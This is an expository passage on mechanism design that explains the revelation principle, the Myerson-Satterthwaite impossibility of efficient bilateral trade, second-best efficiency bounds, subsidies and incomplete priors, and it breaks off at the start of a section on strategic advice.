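# Can any communication protocol guarantee efficient outcomes when players hold private information and the prior is incomplete?

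## What the question asks

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how rules for trading, voting or negotiating perform when participants know things that others do not. Its simplest case is a sale in which the owner of an object and a potential buyer each know privately what it is worth to them. If it is worth more to the buyer, both can gain from a sale at a price between the two values. But the seller can get a higher price by seeming reluctant, and the buyer can get a lower one by seeming unimpressed. If both overdo it, they lose a sale that would have benefited them both.

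*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007), Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture in economics, gives a numerical example of this case. The object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 100 or 20 dollars to the buyer. Each value has probability one half, and the two traders' values are independent. The seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100 can gain at many prices, and Myerson calls them weak. He calls the seller with value 80 and the buyer with value 20 strong. A sale is worthwhile unless both traders are strong.

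Suppose a mediator privately asks each trader for their value and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two. If both traders were honest, they would complete every worthwhile sale. But a weak seller who expects the buyer to be honest gains by lying. Admitting to a value of 0 brings a price of 10 or 50 with equal chances, an average of 30. Claiming a value of 80 brings a price of 90 half the time and no sale otherwise, an average of 45. So the seller claims 80 and loses the sale to the buyer who would have paid 10.

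Could a cleverer exchange of messages, with more rounds or a different price rule, bring about every worthwhile sale whatever the two values turn out to be? Could it still do so if the mediator did not know those probabilities of one half, if the traders disagreed about them, or if the true value was one that nobody had considered? The same question arises for neighbours who share the cost of a road, for an adviser who has a stake in what the listener decides, and for states that bargain under the threat of war.

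### Types, protocols and equilibria

A player's *type* is everything the player privately knows that matters to the outcome, which in the sale is one number. A *prior* assigns probabilities to the players' types before anyone learns their own. It is a *common prior* if all players share it and know that they do. Myerson's common prior gives each of the four combinations of values a probability of one quarter.

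A *protocol* is a set of rules for who may send which messages and when, and for how the messages lead to an outcome. Haggling, sealed-bid auctions and ballots are all protocols. If somebody enforces the outcome, including any payments, the protocol is a *mechanism*. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system with a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. *Cheap talk* is the opposite extreme, in which messages are costless, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

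Judging a protocol requires a forecast of what people will do under it. The usual forecast is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player expects to gain by deviating alone. A strategy specifies what a player sends for each type they might have. Players work out their expected gains from the prior, so the prior enters nearly every result in the field.

A mechanism in which players report their types is *direct*. It is *incentive compatible* if no player gains by misreporting their type when the others report truthfully. The halfway-price plan fails this test because a player can expect 45 dollars from lying and 30 from telling the truth. A sale usually has to meet two more conditions. Under *voluntary participation*, each player, knowing their own type, expects to do at least as well as by staying out. Under *budget balance*, the payments among the players sum to zero, so no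 outsider subsidises them. Without budget balance, the sale would be easy to arrange. An outsider could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither trader's report would then affect their own price, so neither would have a reason to lie. In Myerson's example the outsider would lose 35 dollars on average, which equals the average gain from the sales.

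### Efficiency at three moments

An outcome is *ex post efficient* if, given everyone's actual types, no other feasible outcome is better for one player and worse for none. In the sale, this means the object ends up with whoever values it more. The *gains from trade* are the buyer's value minus the seller's cost when the object is sold. They are 100 when both traders are weak, 20 when just one is, and 35 on average over the four combinations of types.

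Players can also compare whole mechanisms before the outcome is decided. At the *interim* stage, each player knows only their own type, and a mechanism is efficient if no other feasible one is at least as good for every type of every player and better for some type. At the *ex ante* stage, nobody knows their type, so each player averages over all the types they might have. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, one for each combination of the three stages and two meanings of "feasible", which can cover every conceivable rule or only the incentive-compatible ones.

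Myerson's example makes the stages easy to tell apart. Take plans that treat the two traders alike. Two weak traders always trade at 50. A weak and a strong trader trade with probability *q*, and the weak one makes a profit of *y* on that sale. A weak trader who reports honestly expects 0.5*qy* + 25, and one who pretends to be strong expects 0.5*q*(100 − *y*), so honesty pays only if *q* ≤ 25/(50 − *y*). A strong trader makes 20 − *y* on a sale and stays in only if *y* ≤ 20. Three plans go right up to the honesty limit:

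| Weak trader's profit *y* on a sale to or from a strong one | Chance *q* of that sale | Strong trader expects | Weak trader expects | Either trader expects before learning their type | Chance of missing a worthwhile sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5/6 | 0 | 33.33 | 16.67 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 5/8 | 3.13 | 28.13 | 15.63 | 3/16 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 1/4 |

Before they learn their values, both traders would pick the plan with *y* = 20. A seller who knows that the object is worth 80 to them gets nothing from that plan and would rather have *y* = 0. No incentive-compatible plan improves on any of the three for every type, so all three are interim efficient among incentive-compatible plans. Only *y* = 20 is also ex ante efficient among those plans, and none of the three is ex post efficient.

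Even the best of them works only if the mediator keeps each player's report secret from the other. A weak seller who learned that the buyer had reported being weak could claim to be strong and expect 5/6 × 80, about 67, instead of 50.

The *first best* is the largest gain that would be possible if all types were known, here 35 dollars. The *second best* is the largest gain possible under a mechanism that is incentive-compatible, voluntary and unsubsidised, here 33.33 dollars.

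### Efficiency within what incentives allow

If "efficient" means only that no other incentive-compatible mechanism is better for some and worse for none, then an efficient protocol exists almost by definition. With finitely many types, the incentive-compatible and voluntary plans are the solutions to a finite list of inequalities. At least one solution always exists, because "never trade" satisfies them all. Its outcome doesn't depend on reports, so nobody gains by lying. Some solution maximizes a weighted sum of the players' expected payoffs. That plan is incentive efficient, because any plan that was better for one type and worse for none would have a larger sum. In Myerson's example, the *y* = 20 plan maximizes the sum when the weights are equal. When a strong trader's dollar is weighted more than five thirds as heavily as a weak trader's, the *y* = 0 plan has a larger sum than the *y*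 = 20 plan.

Removing the prior does not change this much. *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* (Čopič 2017) considers players who know which types are possible but not how likely they are. A rule is robustly efficient if no other feasible rule does at least as well for every player at every combination of types and better for some player at one of them. Such rules can again be found by maximising weighted sums. In both of the paper's worked examples, one about a public good and one about allocating a private good, robustly efficient rules still leave some surplus unrealised with positive probability.

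According to Čopič, Holmstrom and Myerson rejected combining ex post evaluation with incentive constraints because nobody has anything left to hide once all information is public, so the unconstrained standard is the right one. Čopič objects that a rule no institution could implement is not an alternative to one that some institution can. This objection seems right as advice for choosing between institutions. But applying Čopič's standard to the question about protocols would settle it before any protocol had been examined, so the question has content only if "efficient" means ex post efficient, with no allowance for incentives.

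People may not stick with an incentive-efficient rule. Holmstrom and Myerson gave an example of one that everyone concerned may vote to reject. Much depends on when the players commit to their rules. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examined how private information and the timing of that commitment together limit what contracts can achieve. Two traders who signed up to the *y* = 20 plan before learning their values would both be content with it, but a strong seller asked to sign afterwards would hold out for something else.

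### One theorem for every protocol

Nobody can list every protocol and check that none works. The *revelation principle*, which several economists found independently in the late 1970s, makes this unnecessary because a direct, incentive-compatible mechanism can produce any equilibrium outcome of any protocol.

In any equilibrium of a protocol, player *i* of type *t* sends some message *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), which in a protocol with many rounds is a complete plan for the conversation. A mediator could instead collect reports of the players' types, work out the messages that players of those types would have sent, and impose the outcome those messages would have led to. If a player of type *t* could gain by reporting another type *t′*, the same player could have gained in the original protocol by sending *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t′*) instead of *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), which is impossible in equilibrium.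 Honesty is therefore an equilibrium under the mediator, and every combination of types leads to the same outcome and payments as before, so voluntary participation and budget balance also carry over.

The halfway-price plan illustrates the construction. In one of its equilibria, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer answers honestly. The equivalent direct mechanism is a sale at 90 whenever the buyer reports 100, whatever the seller reports. This mechanism is unfavorable to the buyer, but nobody gains by lying.

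To rule out every protocol, it is then enough to show that no honest direct mechanism guarantees efficient outcomes. In Myerson's example, completing every worthwhile sale means *q* = 1. Honesty then requires *y* to be at least 25, but a strong trader walks away if *y* is above 20. Asymmetric plans do not help, because averaging one with its mirror image gives a symmetric plan that meets the same conditions. In 1983, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used the same method to prove the general impossibility for values spread over a continuous range. The conclusion also covers cheap talk, since a mediator who can enforce outcomes can copy any conversation and the decisions that follow it.

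The principle requires the mediator to be bound to the announced plan and unable to exploit the reports. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, prepared for a course at MIT, calls the principle a "testing device" and stresses that commitment is critical. The principle also requires that every type be able to send any message that another type can send. Under *verifiable disclosure*, players can prove their type or withhold it but cannot fake it, so the step in which one type imitates another's message may fail.

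The most important assumption here is that the mediator knows the prior. The halfway-price plan has another equilibrium in which each weak trader claims to be strong with probability 0.6. The other side then admits weakness with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so an honest report brings 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, a false one brings 0.2 × 90 = 18, and the weak trader is indifferent. If traders were weak with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same balance would require lying with probability 0.75. To lie on the traders' behalf, a mediator has to know which probability of lying to use. In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, a survey of auctions and exchanges that must work under any prior, Hartline (2026) argues more generally that a designer who does not know the prior is not free to simulate the players' strategies, and that some other protocol can occasionally do what no honest direct mechanism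 can do without the prior.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

The halfway-price plan has three equilibria. In one, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest. In another, the buyer always claims 20 and the seller is honest. The average gains from trade are 30 dollars in both. In the third, each trader lies with probability 0.6, and the average gains are 20 dollars. The rules don't determine which equilibrium the traders will reach.

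A protocol can "guarantee" efficiency in the weak sense that some equilibrium is efficient, or in the strong sense that every equilibrium is. The two can differ greatly, as in a double auction, where the buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at a price between the two if the buyer's is higher. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Leininger, Linhart and Radner found that this auction has infinitely many equilibria, with results ranging from incentive efficient to no gains at all. Implementation theory, which Eric Maskin pioneered in 1977, studies how to design rules whose equilibria are all good. Palfrey and Srivastava later modified the double auction so that all its equilibria are incentive efficient.

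The revelation principle belongs to the weak sense, because the mediator in the proof copies one chosen equilibrium and may create others. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that a designer can restrict attention to honest direct mechanisms in every environment only by assuming that the players will settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best. In the smallest version of the proof's construction, two agents each have type 0 or 1 with equal probability and report one of those numbers. Each agent loses 1 if exactly one of them lies and nothing otherwise. The all-honest and all-lying equilibria are both stable, and the designer prefers the honest one. Now add a third message, with payoffs that make it better than lying whatever the other agent does, and make the truth better than the third message once lying is ruled out. Honesty is then the only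 equilibrium. No direct mechanism can achieve this, because it has only as many messages as there are types.

Payments can solve much of this problem. Whitmeyer showed that if the prior is known, types are independent, each type affects only its owner's payoff, and payments can be any size, a designer can approximate the outcome of any equilibrium as closely as desired with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful reporting. But these payments need not sum to zero, so the method is of little use to two traders without an outside funder.

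An impossibility proved for the weak sense also holds for the strong sense, because if no equilibrium is efficient, then not all of them are. A positive result for the weak sense does not establish the strong one, because a protocol with one efficient equilibrium may also have several inefficient ones. Claiming that such a protocol guarantees efficiency requires a further argument that players will avoid those.

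### Four readings of "incomplete prior"

"Incomplete information" is a standard term in game theory for games in which players have private types, but "incomplete prior" has no settled meaning. It can describe at least four situations, and a protocol that works in one may fail in another. The goal is the same in all four, because ex post efficiency doesn't depend on probabilities. The situations differ in what the players and the designer believe, and therefore in how they act.

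The players may have a prior that the rules cannot use. Hartline's example is eBay, where someone selling a second-hand guitar has a fair idea of what guitarists will pay and sets the price accordingly, while the company uses the same rules for every kind of item.

The players themselves may instead hold a set of priors. For example, an old radio might be worth 50 dollars if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and a shopper can say only that the chance it works is between 30% and 70%. A *maxmin player* judges each action by its worst expected result over the set, so a maxmin shopper would pay at most 15 dollars. Judging by the worst case also changes incentives, because the prior that makes an honest report look worst may differ from the one that makes a lie look worst.

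Players' priors may also differ. Suppose one friend gives the local football team a 70 per cent chance of winning on Saturday, another gives it 40 per cent, and they bet 10 dollars at even odds. By their own estimates, the first expects to gain 4 dollars and the second 2. The bet is therefore better than not betting ex ante, with each friend using their own prior, even though ex post it only moves money from one to the other. Such disagreement is less of a problem at the interim stage, which depends only on what each type believes. Holmstrom and Myerson showed that one can establish the efficiency of an incentive-compatible rule by checking only events that are common knowledge among the players. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends a version of that result to types that do not derive from any prior.

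Lastly, the prior may give the truth zero probability. For example, a tenant negotiating the rent might think there is a 50% chance that the landlord is in a hurry to let and a 50% chance that the landlord can wait, when in fact the landlord has decided to sell the house. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the prior probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The tenant will keep treating every offer and refusal as evidence of hurry or patience, and may respond to each in the best way given those beliefs.

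## One seller and one buyer with secret values

When each trader has only two possible values, changing the numbers in Myerson's example can remove the difficulty. Suppose the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal chances, and the two trade at a price of 2 if both agree. They trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only case where they should, and neither has a reason to lie. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gave this example and also proved that no protocol completes every worthwhile sale once the two values can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges.

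### What the theorem assumes

A seller owns one indivisible object. Selling it costs the seller *c*, and the object is worth *v* to the buyer. Each trader knows their own number but not the other's. The two numbers are drawn independently from priors that both traders know. Each prior has positive density throughout an interval, and the two intervals overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.

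Both traders are risk neutral, and the object's value to each does not depend on how much money they have. A buyer who values the object at *v* and pays *p* for it gains *v* − *p*. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. Participation is voluntary, and no outsider adds money.

Under these assumptions, no incentive-compatible mechanism is ex post efficient. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium of any protocol is either, "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be" (Myerson and Satterthwaite).

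In 1961 William Vickrey showed that efficiency without a subsidy is impossible if honesty must be each trader's best choice whatever the other does. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy by requiring only that honesty be an equilibrium. But some types expect to do worse in these mechanisms than if they had not taken part. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this flaw is unavoidable when one trader owns the object and the other wants it.

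### The proof for values between 0 and 1

Suppose *c* and *v* are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale takes place, a buyer who reports *v* gets the object with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A seller who reports *c* sells with probability 1 − *c*.

Write *B*(*v*) for the profit that an honest buyer with value *v* expects. This buyer could report a slightly lower value *w* instead. They would then get the object with probability *w* and make the same payments as an honest buyer with value *w*, but would enjoy an extra *v* − *w* whenever they got the object. Honesty therefore requires

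*B*(*v*) ≥ *B*(*w*) + (*v* − *w*)*w*.

A buyer with value *w* must not gain by reporting *v* either, so

*B*(*w*) ≥ *B*(*v*) − (*v* − *w*)*v*.

Together these imply that the average slope of *B* from *w* to *v* lies between *w* and *v*. As *w* approaches *v*, the slope at *v* must therefore equal *v*, so *B*(*v*) = *B*(0) + *v*²/2. The same steps for the seller's expected profit *S*(*c*) give *S*(*c*) = *S*(1) + (1 − *c*)²/2.

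The average of *v*²/2 over all buyers and the average of (1 − *c*)²/2 over all sellers are both 1/6. *B*(0) and *S*(1) cannot be negative, because the buyer with value 0 and the seller with cost 1 can stay out. The two traders' expected gains must therefore total at least 1/3. Trade creates only 1/6 on average, which is the mean of max(*v* − *c*, 0), so someone else has to supply at least 1/6.

The earlier payments, in which an outsider charges the buyer the seller's cost and pays the seller the buyer's value, produce these profits. They are the simplest case of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which apply to many other decisions. On each sale the outsider loses *v* − *c*, the whole gain from that sale, so its expected loss is 1/6. Another payment rule could spread the loss differently, but the proof fixes each type's expected profit up to a constant, so no rule can make the expected loss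 smaller.

An entry fee of 1/12 from each trader would cover the outsider's loss if everyone took part. But a buyer with a value *v* below about 0.41 would stay out, because the expected gain before the fee, *v*²/2, is less than 1/12. Sellers with costs above about 0.59 would stay out for the same reason. Charging only buyers with high values would not work, since they would report lower values.

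For other priors, let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the seller's cost is below *t*, and *G*(*t*) the probability that the buyer's value is below *t*. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is the integral of *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost. The integral is positive because, at every *t* inside the overlap of the two ranges, there is a positive chance that the seller's cost is below *t* and the buyer's value is above it. With uniform priors, it is the integral of *t*(1 − *t*) from 0 to 1, or 1/6.

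### Splitting the difference

How much must two traders lose if nobody subsidises them? Each sale adds *v* − *c* to what the traders can share, but it also raises the profits that the mechanism has to leave them. If a buyer with value *v* gets the object more often, every buyer with a higher value has a better lie available and must receive more to stay honest. Those buyers make up a share 1 − *v* of all buyers. Likewise, sellers with costs below *c*, a share *c* of all sellers, must receive more. The sale therefore changes the common fund by

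(*v* − *c*) − (1 − *v*) − *c* = 2(*v* − *c*) − 1.

A sale adds money to the fund if the gap between value and cost is more than 1/2, and takes money out if the gap is smaller. The best plan allows sales from the largest gap down until the fund is empty, which happens at a gap of 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite stated the budget condition as an average gap of at least 1/2 over the sales that take place. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average would be only 1/3.

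A simple protocol achieves this optimum. Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied the double auction in which the traders split the difference, so that a sale takes place halfway between the two prices they name. Suppose the buyer bids (2/3)*v* + 1/12, so that bids are uniform between 1/12 and 3/4. A seller who raises the asking price *a* by a cent gains half a cent on every sale that still goes through, but loses the sales on which the bid had only just met the price, each worth *a* − *c*. The two effects balance when

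(1/2)(3/4 − *a*) = *a* − *c*,

which gives *a* = (2/3)*c* + 1/4. Against such a seller, the same calculation leads the buyer back to the original bidding rule, so the two rules form an equilibrium.

In this equilibrium, a seller with cost 0 asks for 1/4 and a buyer with value 1 bids only 3/4. The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. The traders therefore make a deal in 9/32 of all possible pairings, about 28%, although a deal would be worthwhile in half of all pairings. The sales they miss are the ones with the smallest gains. Their average gain is 9/64, or 0.141, about 84% of the first best of 1/6, or 0.167, which they would get if they knew each other's values.

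No rules could get these two traders more than 84% of the first best, and under these rules they get that much only if they settle on the right equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each trader names 1/2 if a sale at that price suits them, and otherwise names an extreme price that prevents a sale. The average gain is then 1/8, which is 75% of the first best. In a third equilibrium, the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0. They never trade, and neither gains by changing their price alone.

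### How large the loss can be

The second best was about 95% of the first best in Myerson's example and 84% with uniform priors. For decades nobody knew how low the ratio could go. The best lower bound on the worst-case ratio was 0.317, from a mechanism in which a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the best upper bound was 0.736. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the worst case is exactly one half. For any independent priors with a finite first best, some incentive-compatible, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism gets at least half of the first best, and no larger fraction can be guaranteed for all such priors.

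The proof starts by putting a price on money in the common fund. In the uniform example, at a price of 1/2, a sale with gap *d* is worth *d* in gains plus half of 2*d* − 1 in funds. The total is 2*d* − 1/2, which is positive exactly when *d* exceeds 1/4, and the best plan is to make exactly these sales. In general, each price has a largest achievable total of gains plus priced funds, and the second best equals the smallest of these totals. So it is enough to find, for every price, a rule for deciding which pairs trade whose total is at least half the first best. The rule is easier to find because it does not have to balance its budget.

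Next, Liu and colleagues hold the price and the seller's prior fixed. A minimax theorem lets them choose the rule before they know the buyer's prior, and the requirement then splits into a separate inequality for each possible buyer value. They go through these values from lowest to highest, copying the rule from the value below each time. If the inequality fails, they add sales at the lowest seller values until it holds.

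Every sale to a low-value buyer raises the profit owed to all higher-value buyers, which makes the later inequalities harder to satisfy, so the procedure might reach a point at which no further sale helps. Liu and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. They suppose that the procedure fails on some input, take the shortest such input, and construct a shorter one on which it also fails.

Under the priors that bring the ratio down to one half, most buyers have values near 0 and most sellers have costs near 1, so few pairs should trade. A small share of buyers have values of exactly 1, and a small share of sellers have costs of exactly 0. Only a sale between a seller at 0 and a buyer at 1 pays into the fund. The best mechanism spends that money on sales that involve a seller at 0 or a buyer at 1, and it misses every sale that involves neither.

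The size of this loss depends on how fast high values become rare. If the chance that the buyer's value exceeds *x* falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*x*, and the seller's prior is the mirror image, the ratio tends to 2/π, or 64%, as the extremes become rarer. If the chance falls like *x* to the power −3/4, the ratio tends to 54%. As the exponent approaches −1, the ratio approaches 50%. But if the exponent is exactly −1, Liu and colleagues found that the second best achieves almost all of the first best as the extremes become rarer. The worst priors are therefore close to priors under which traders lose almost nothing, and one half is better read as a limit than as a forecast for a typical sale.

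Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, extended the bound to markets with many buyers and sellers, where each trades at most one unit and may be able to trade only with certain partners. Their proof differs in starting from the set of efficient sales and shrinking it at random towards the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs, so that the remaining sales leave the traders less profit. They show that enough of the gains remain at every price of funds.

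All of these figures assume a mechanism built around the prior. Losses in a real market are harder to measure, because only the traders know their values. A failed negotiation doesn't prove waste, since half of all pairs in the uniform example should fail to trade. Larsen (2021), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied this problem in wholesale used-car auctions. Outcomes there can be compared with two theoretical benchmarks, the first best and the second best. The gap between the two is the loss caused by private information, and no change in the rules can close it without a subsidy. If bargaining also falls short of the second best, better rules or a better equilibrium could recover the difference.

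### What a subsidy buys

Bei and colleagues also worked out how much efficiency an outside subsidy can guarantee. They measure the subsidy as a share of the first best, which the designer can calculate from the priors. The table compares their worst-case figures with the uniform example. In that example, a plan that completes all sales with a gap of at least *g* needs a subsidy of (1 − *g*)²(1 − 4*g*) times the first best and achieves (1 − *g*)²(1 + 2*g*) times the first best.

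| Subsidy as a share of the first best | Share of the first best guaranteed for every prior | Share obtained with uniform priors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A subsidy of 1% of the first best raises the worst-case guarantee by more than six percentage points, but it raises efficiency under uniform priors by only half a point. The last few per cent of efficiency are expensive. Full efficiency for every prior requires a subsidy equal to the entire first best, and the uniform example already needs that much.

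A sponsor may care about the largest bill as well as the average one. When the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value, the average bill with uniform priors is 1/6, but it can reach 1 if the cost is 0 and the value is 1. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, showed how to cap it at 1/4. They add a charge to each trader that depends only on the other trader's report, so honesty remains the best choice whatever the other does. The buyer pays an extra 1/2 − *c* if the seller's cost is below 1/2, and the seller pays an extra *v* − 1/2 if the buyer's value is above 1/2. Each trader also gets back 1/8, the average extra charge, so participation stays voluntary.

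When the cost is 0 and the value is 1, the buyer now pays 3/8, the seller receives 5/8, and the sponsor pays the difference of 1/4. The sponsor also pays 1/4 in many cases without a sale, but sometimes collects money, so its average payment is still 1/6. Le and colleagues showed that no efficient mechanism of this kind has a lower maximum payment for the sponsor. If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, a mechanism can make the sponsor's payment exactly 1/6 every time.

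### When both traders know that they can gain

If the ranges do not overlap, the impossibility disappears. Suppose the seller's cost is between 0 and 1 and the buyer's value is between 1 and 2. A fixed price of 1 is acceptable to every type of both traders, so they always trade, and no report affects the price. This works because it is common knowledge that the sale is worthwhile, so the efficient decision does not depend on the traders' secrets.

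In the next table, the seller's cost stays uniform between 0 and 1 while the buyer's range moves upwards, from full overlap with the seller's range to none. The subsidy needed for efficiency, calculated from Myerson and Satterthwaite's integral, rises at first but falls steadily as a share of the first best.

| Buyer's value is uniform between | First best | Subsidy needed for full efficiency | Subsidy as a share of the first best |
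|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 52% |
| 0.9 and 1.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 10% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |

In the third row the theorem still applies, so full efficiency is impossible without a subsidy. But a fixed price of 0.95 achieves about 95% of the first best, because only one buyer in twenty and one seller in twenty refuse it. Similarly, in the example with costs of 1 or 4 and values of 0 or 3, spreading a tiny amount of probability over the values in between makes the fixed price of 2 miss some worthwhile sales, but very few. So even when the theorem rules out full efficiency, the loss can be negligible.

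### When a trader can refuse

If the two traders sign a contract before they learn their values, both would accept an entry fee of 1/12. Each expects to gain 1/6 from efficient trade with an outsider's payments, so each still expects 1/12 after the fee, and the two fees cover the outsider's average loss. The contract secures efficiency if it binds both sides from the start, even though a buyer who later learns that their value is 0.2 would want to leave.

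Who owns the object at the start also matters. In an example from Ohio State University lecture notes, two people each own half of the object and would get half of its value by doing nothing. Their values are uniform between 0 and 1. Each reports a value, and the one with the higher report takes the whole object and pays the other a third of that report. Someone with value *v* who reports *w* has an expected payoff of 1/6 + *vw* − *w*²/2, which is largest when *w* = *v*, so reporting truthfully is an equilibrium. The expected payoff is then 1/6 + *v*²/2, which is at least 1/24 more than the *v*/2 from doing nothing, so both people take part. The object always goes to the person who values it more, and no outside money is needed.

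The difference comes from the incentives to lie. A seller wants to exaggerate their value and a buyer wants to understate it, but a half-owner does not know whether they will buy or sell, so the two incentives offset each other. This result also contradicts a popular reading of Ronald Coase's argument that bargaining leads to efficient outcomes whoever owns the property at the start. When values are private, initial ownership can determine whether an efficient outcome is possible.

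### When money matters differently to rich and poor

Quasi-linear preferences are a reasonable approximation when two people trade a second-hand bicycle. They fit less well for a house or a family firm, because what people will pay for such things depends on their wealth. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that the impossibility result depends on assuming quasi-linear preferences.

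In their simplest example, a trader with an amount of money *m* gets a payoff of *m* without the object and (1 + *θ*)*m* with it, where *θ* is the trader's secret type between 0 and 1. The more money a trader has, the more the object adds to their payoff. The seller has 100 dollars and the buyer has 300. A lottery gives the object and all 400 dollars to the seller with probability 1/4, and to the buyer with probability 3/4. A seller of type *θ* expects a payoff of (1/4)(1 + *θ*)400, or 100(1 + *θ*), which is the same as without the lottery. A buyer of type *θ* expects 300(1 + *θ*), compared with 300 without the lottery.

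Nobody reports anything, so nobody can lie. The outcome is efficient, since the object adds most to the payoff of someone who also holds all the money, and any change that helped the loser would hurt the winner. No split of the object and the money is better for both players than some lottery between giving everything to one and giving everything to the other. The example works for any prior over the types.

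The payoff function is chosen to make this lottery attractive, but few people would stake their savings on it. Garratt and Pycia therefore proved a more general result for traders who dislike risk. They assume that the object is a *normal good*, meaning that people will pay more for it when they have more money, and that a higher type raises the payoff from the object proportionally more than the payoff from money. If the traders' payoffs do not depend too strongly on their types, an efficient, incentive-compatible, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism exists for every initial division of the money except possibly one.

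The reason is a second source of gains. In the standard model, a trade creates value only by moving the object to the person who values it more. With a normal good, two people who are equally well off and have the same tastes can both benefit from a lottery that gives the buyer a small chance of getting the object, if the buyer pays the seller some money whenever the seller keeps the object. These gains do not depend on who has the higher type, so they can cover the profits traders must earn to report their types honestly. As preferences approach the quasi-linear case, the extra gains shrink, and so does the range of types that permits efficient trade.

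In slides from 2015, Garratt and Pycia give an example in which efficient trade is possible even though one trader's type can be fifty times the other's. Types are uniform between 2 and 100, and a trader's payoff is the logarithm of their money, plus their type if they hold the object. The seller starts with about 7 × 10⁻²³ of the money and the buyer with the rest, so that the two are equally well off when both have average types. The example therefore shows that efficient trade is possible, but it doesn't describe a realistic market. In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia (2023) report that efficient trade is also possible with levels of risk aversion taken from empirical studies, despite substantial private information.

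The mechanism assigns the object by lottery, with probabilities calculated from the prior over types. According to the slides, Garratt and Pycia also found that, when efficiency requires such a lottery and each trader keeps some money in every outcome, there is in general no efficient and voluntary mechanism under which honesty is best whatever the other trader's type. Honesty is best only on average, given the right prior. Risk aversion therefore removes the impossibility for a designer who knows the prior, but may not for one who doesn't.

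The theorem also needs the traders' values to be independent. Garratt and Pycia point out that McAfee and Reny could get arbitrarily close to efficiency when values are correlated and the priors meet a further condition. With correlated values, each trader's value is evidence about the other's, so a mechanism can make each trader bet on what the other will report. These bets can be very large, and they rely on the prior just as heavily.

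### From one sale to every protocol

A protocol that guaranteed efficient outcomes in every situation would have to do so for the two traders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. By the revelation principle, an efficient equilibrium there would imply an honest direct mechanism with the same outcomes and payments. The traders' expected gains would then have to total 1/3, but the sales create an expected gain of only 1/6. So no protocol can guarantee efficient outcomes in every situation when players are risk-neutral, maximise their expected payoffs, can refuse to take part, receive no subsidy and cannot prove their values.

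One example is enough to refute a claim about every situation. This example is stronger than the argument needs, because every protocol fails in the same sale, even protocols written for that sale by somebody who knows both priors exactly. The argument only requires that each protocol fail in some sale.

An incomplete prior cannot make the guarantee possible. Rules that cannot use the prior are a subset of all rules, and no rule succeeds. A protocol meant for players with any set of priors must also work when the set contains only one. A protocol for players whose priors may differ must also work when they agree, and one that allows for a prior that leaves out the truth must also work when the prior includes it.

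In some cases, however, the proof fails when the prior is incomplete. It adds the buyer's and seller's expected profits and compares the sum with the expected gains from trade, which is valid only if all three averages use the same probabilities. Two traders with different priors can both expect to profit from money that merely passes between them, and a maxmin trader does not average over a single prior. For such players the sum of 1/3 no longer follows, and whether they can trade efficiently needs a separate analysis.

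## An adviser whose interests differ from the listener's

The two traders missed worthwhile sales even though a mediator could enforce any price. Advice usually comes without prices or enforcement. One person has information, another makes the decision, and they can only talk. In an example from Duke University lecture slides (2025), a manager knows how much a firm ought to invest, but the shareholders decide how much it does invest. The manager likes running a large firm and always wants to invest somewhat more than is best for the shareholders.

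Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of such advice in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its best-known version, the adviser knows a number *θ* between 0 and 1, and the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action *a*. The listener loses (*a* − *θ*)² and so wants the action to equal *θ*. The adviser loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)² and so wants it to equal *θ* + *b*, where the bias *b* is positive.

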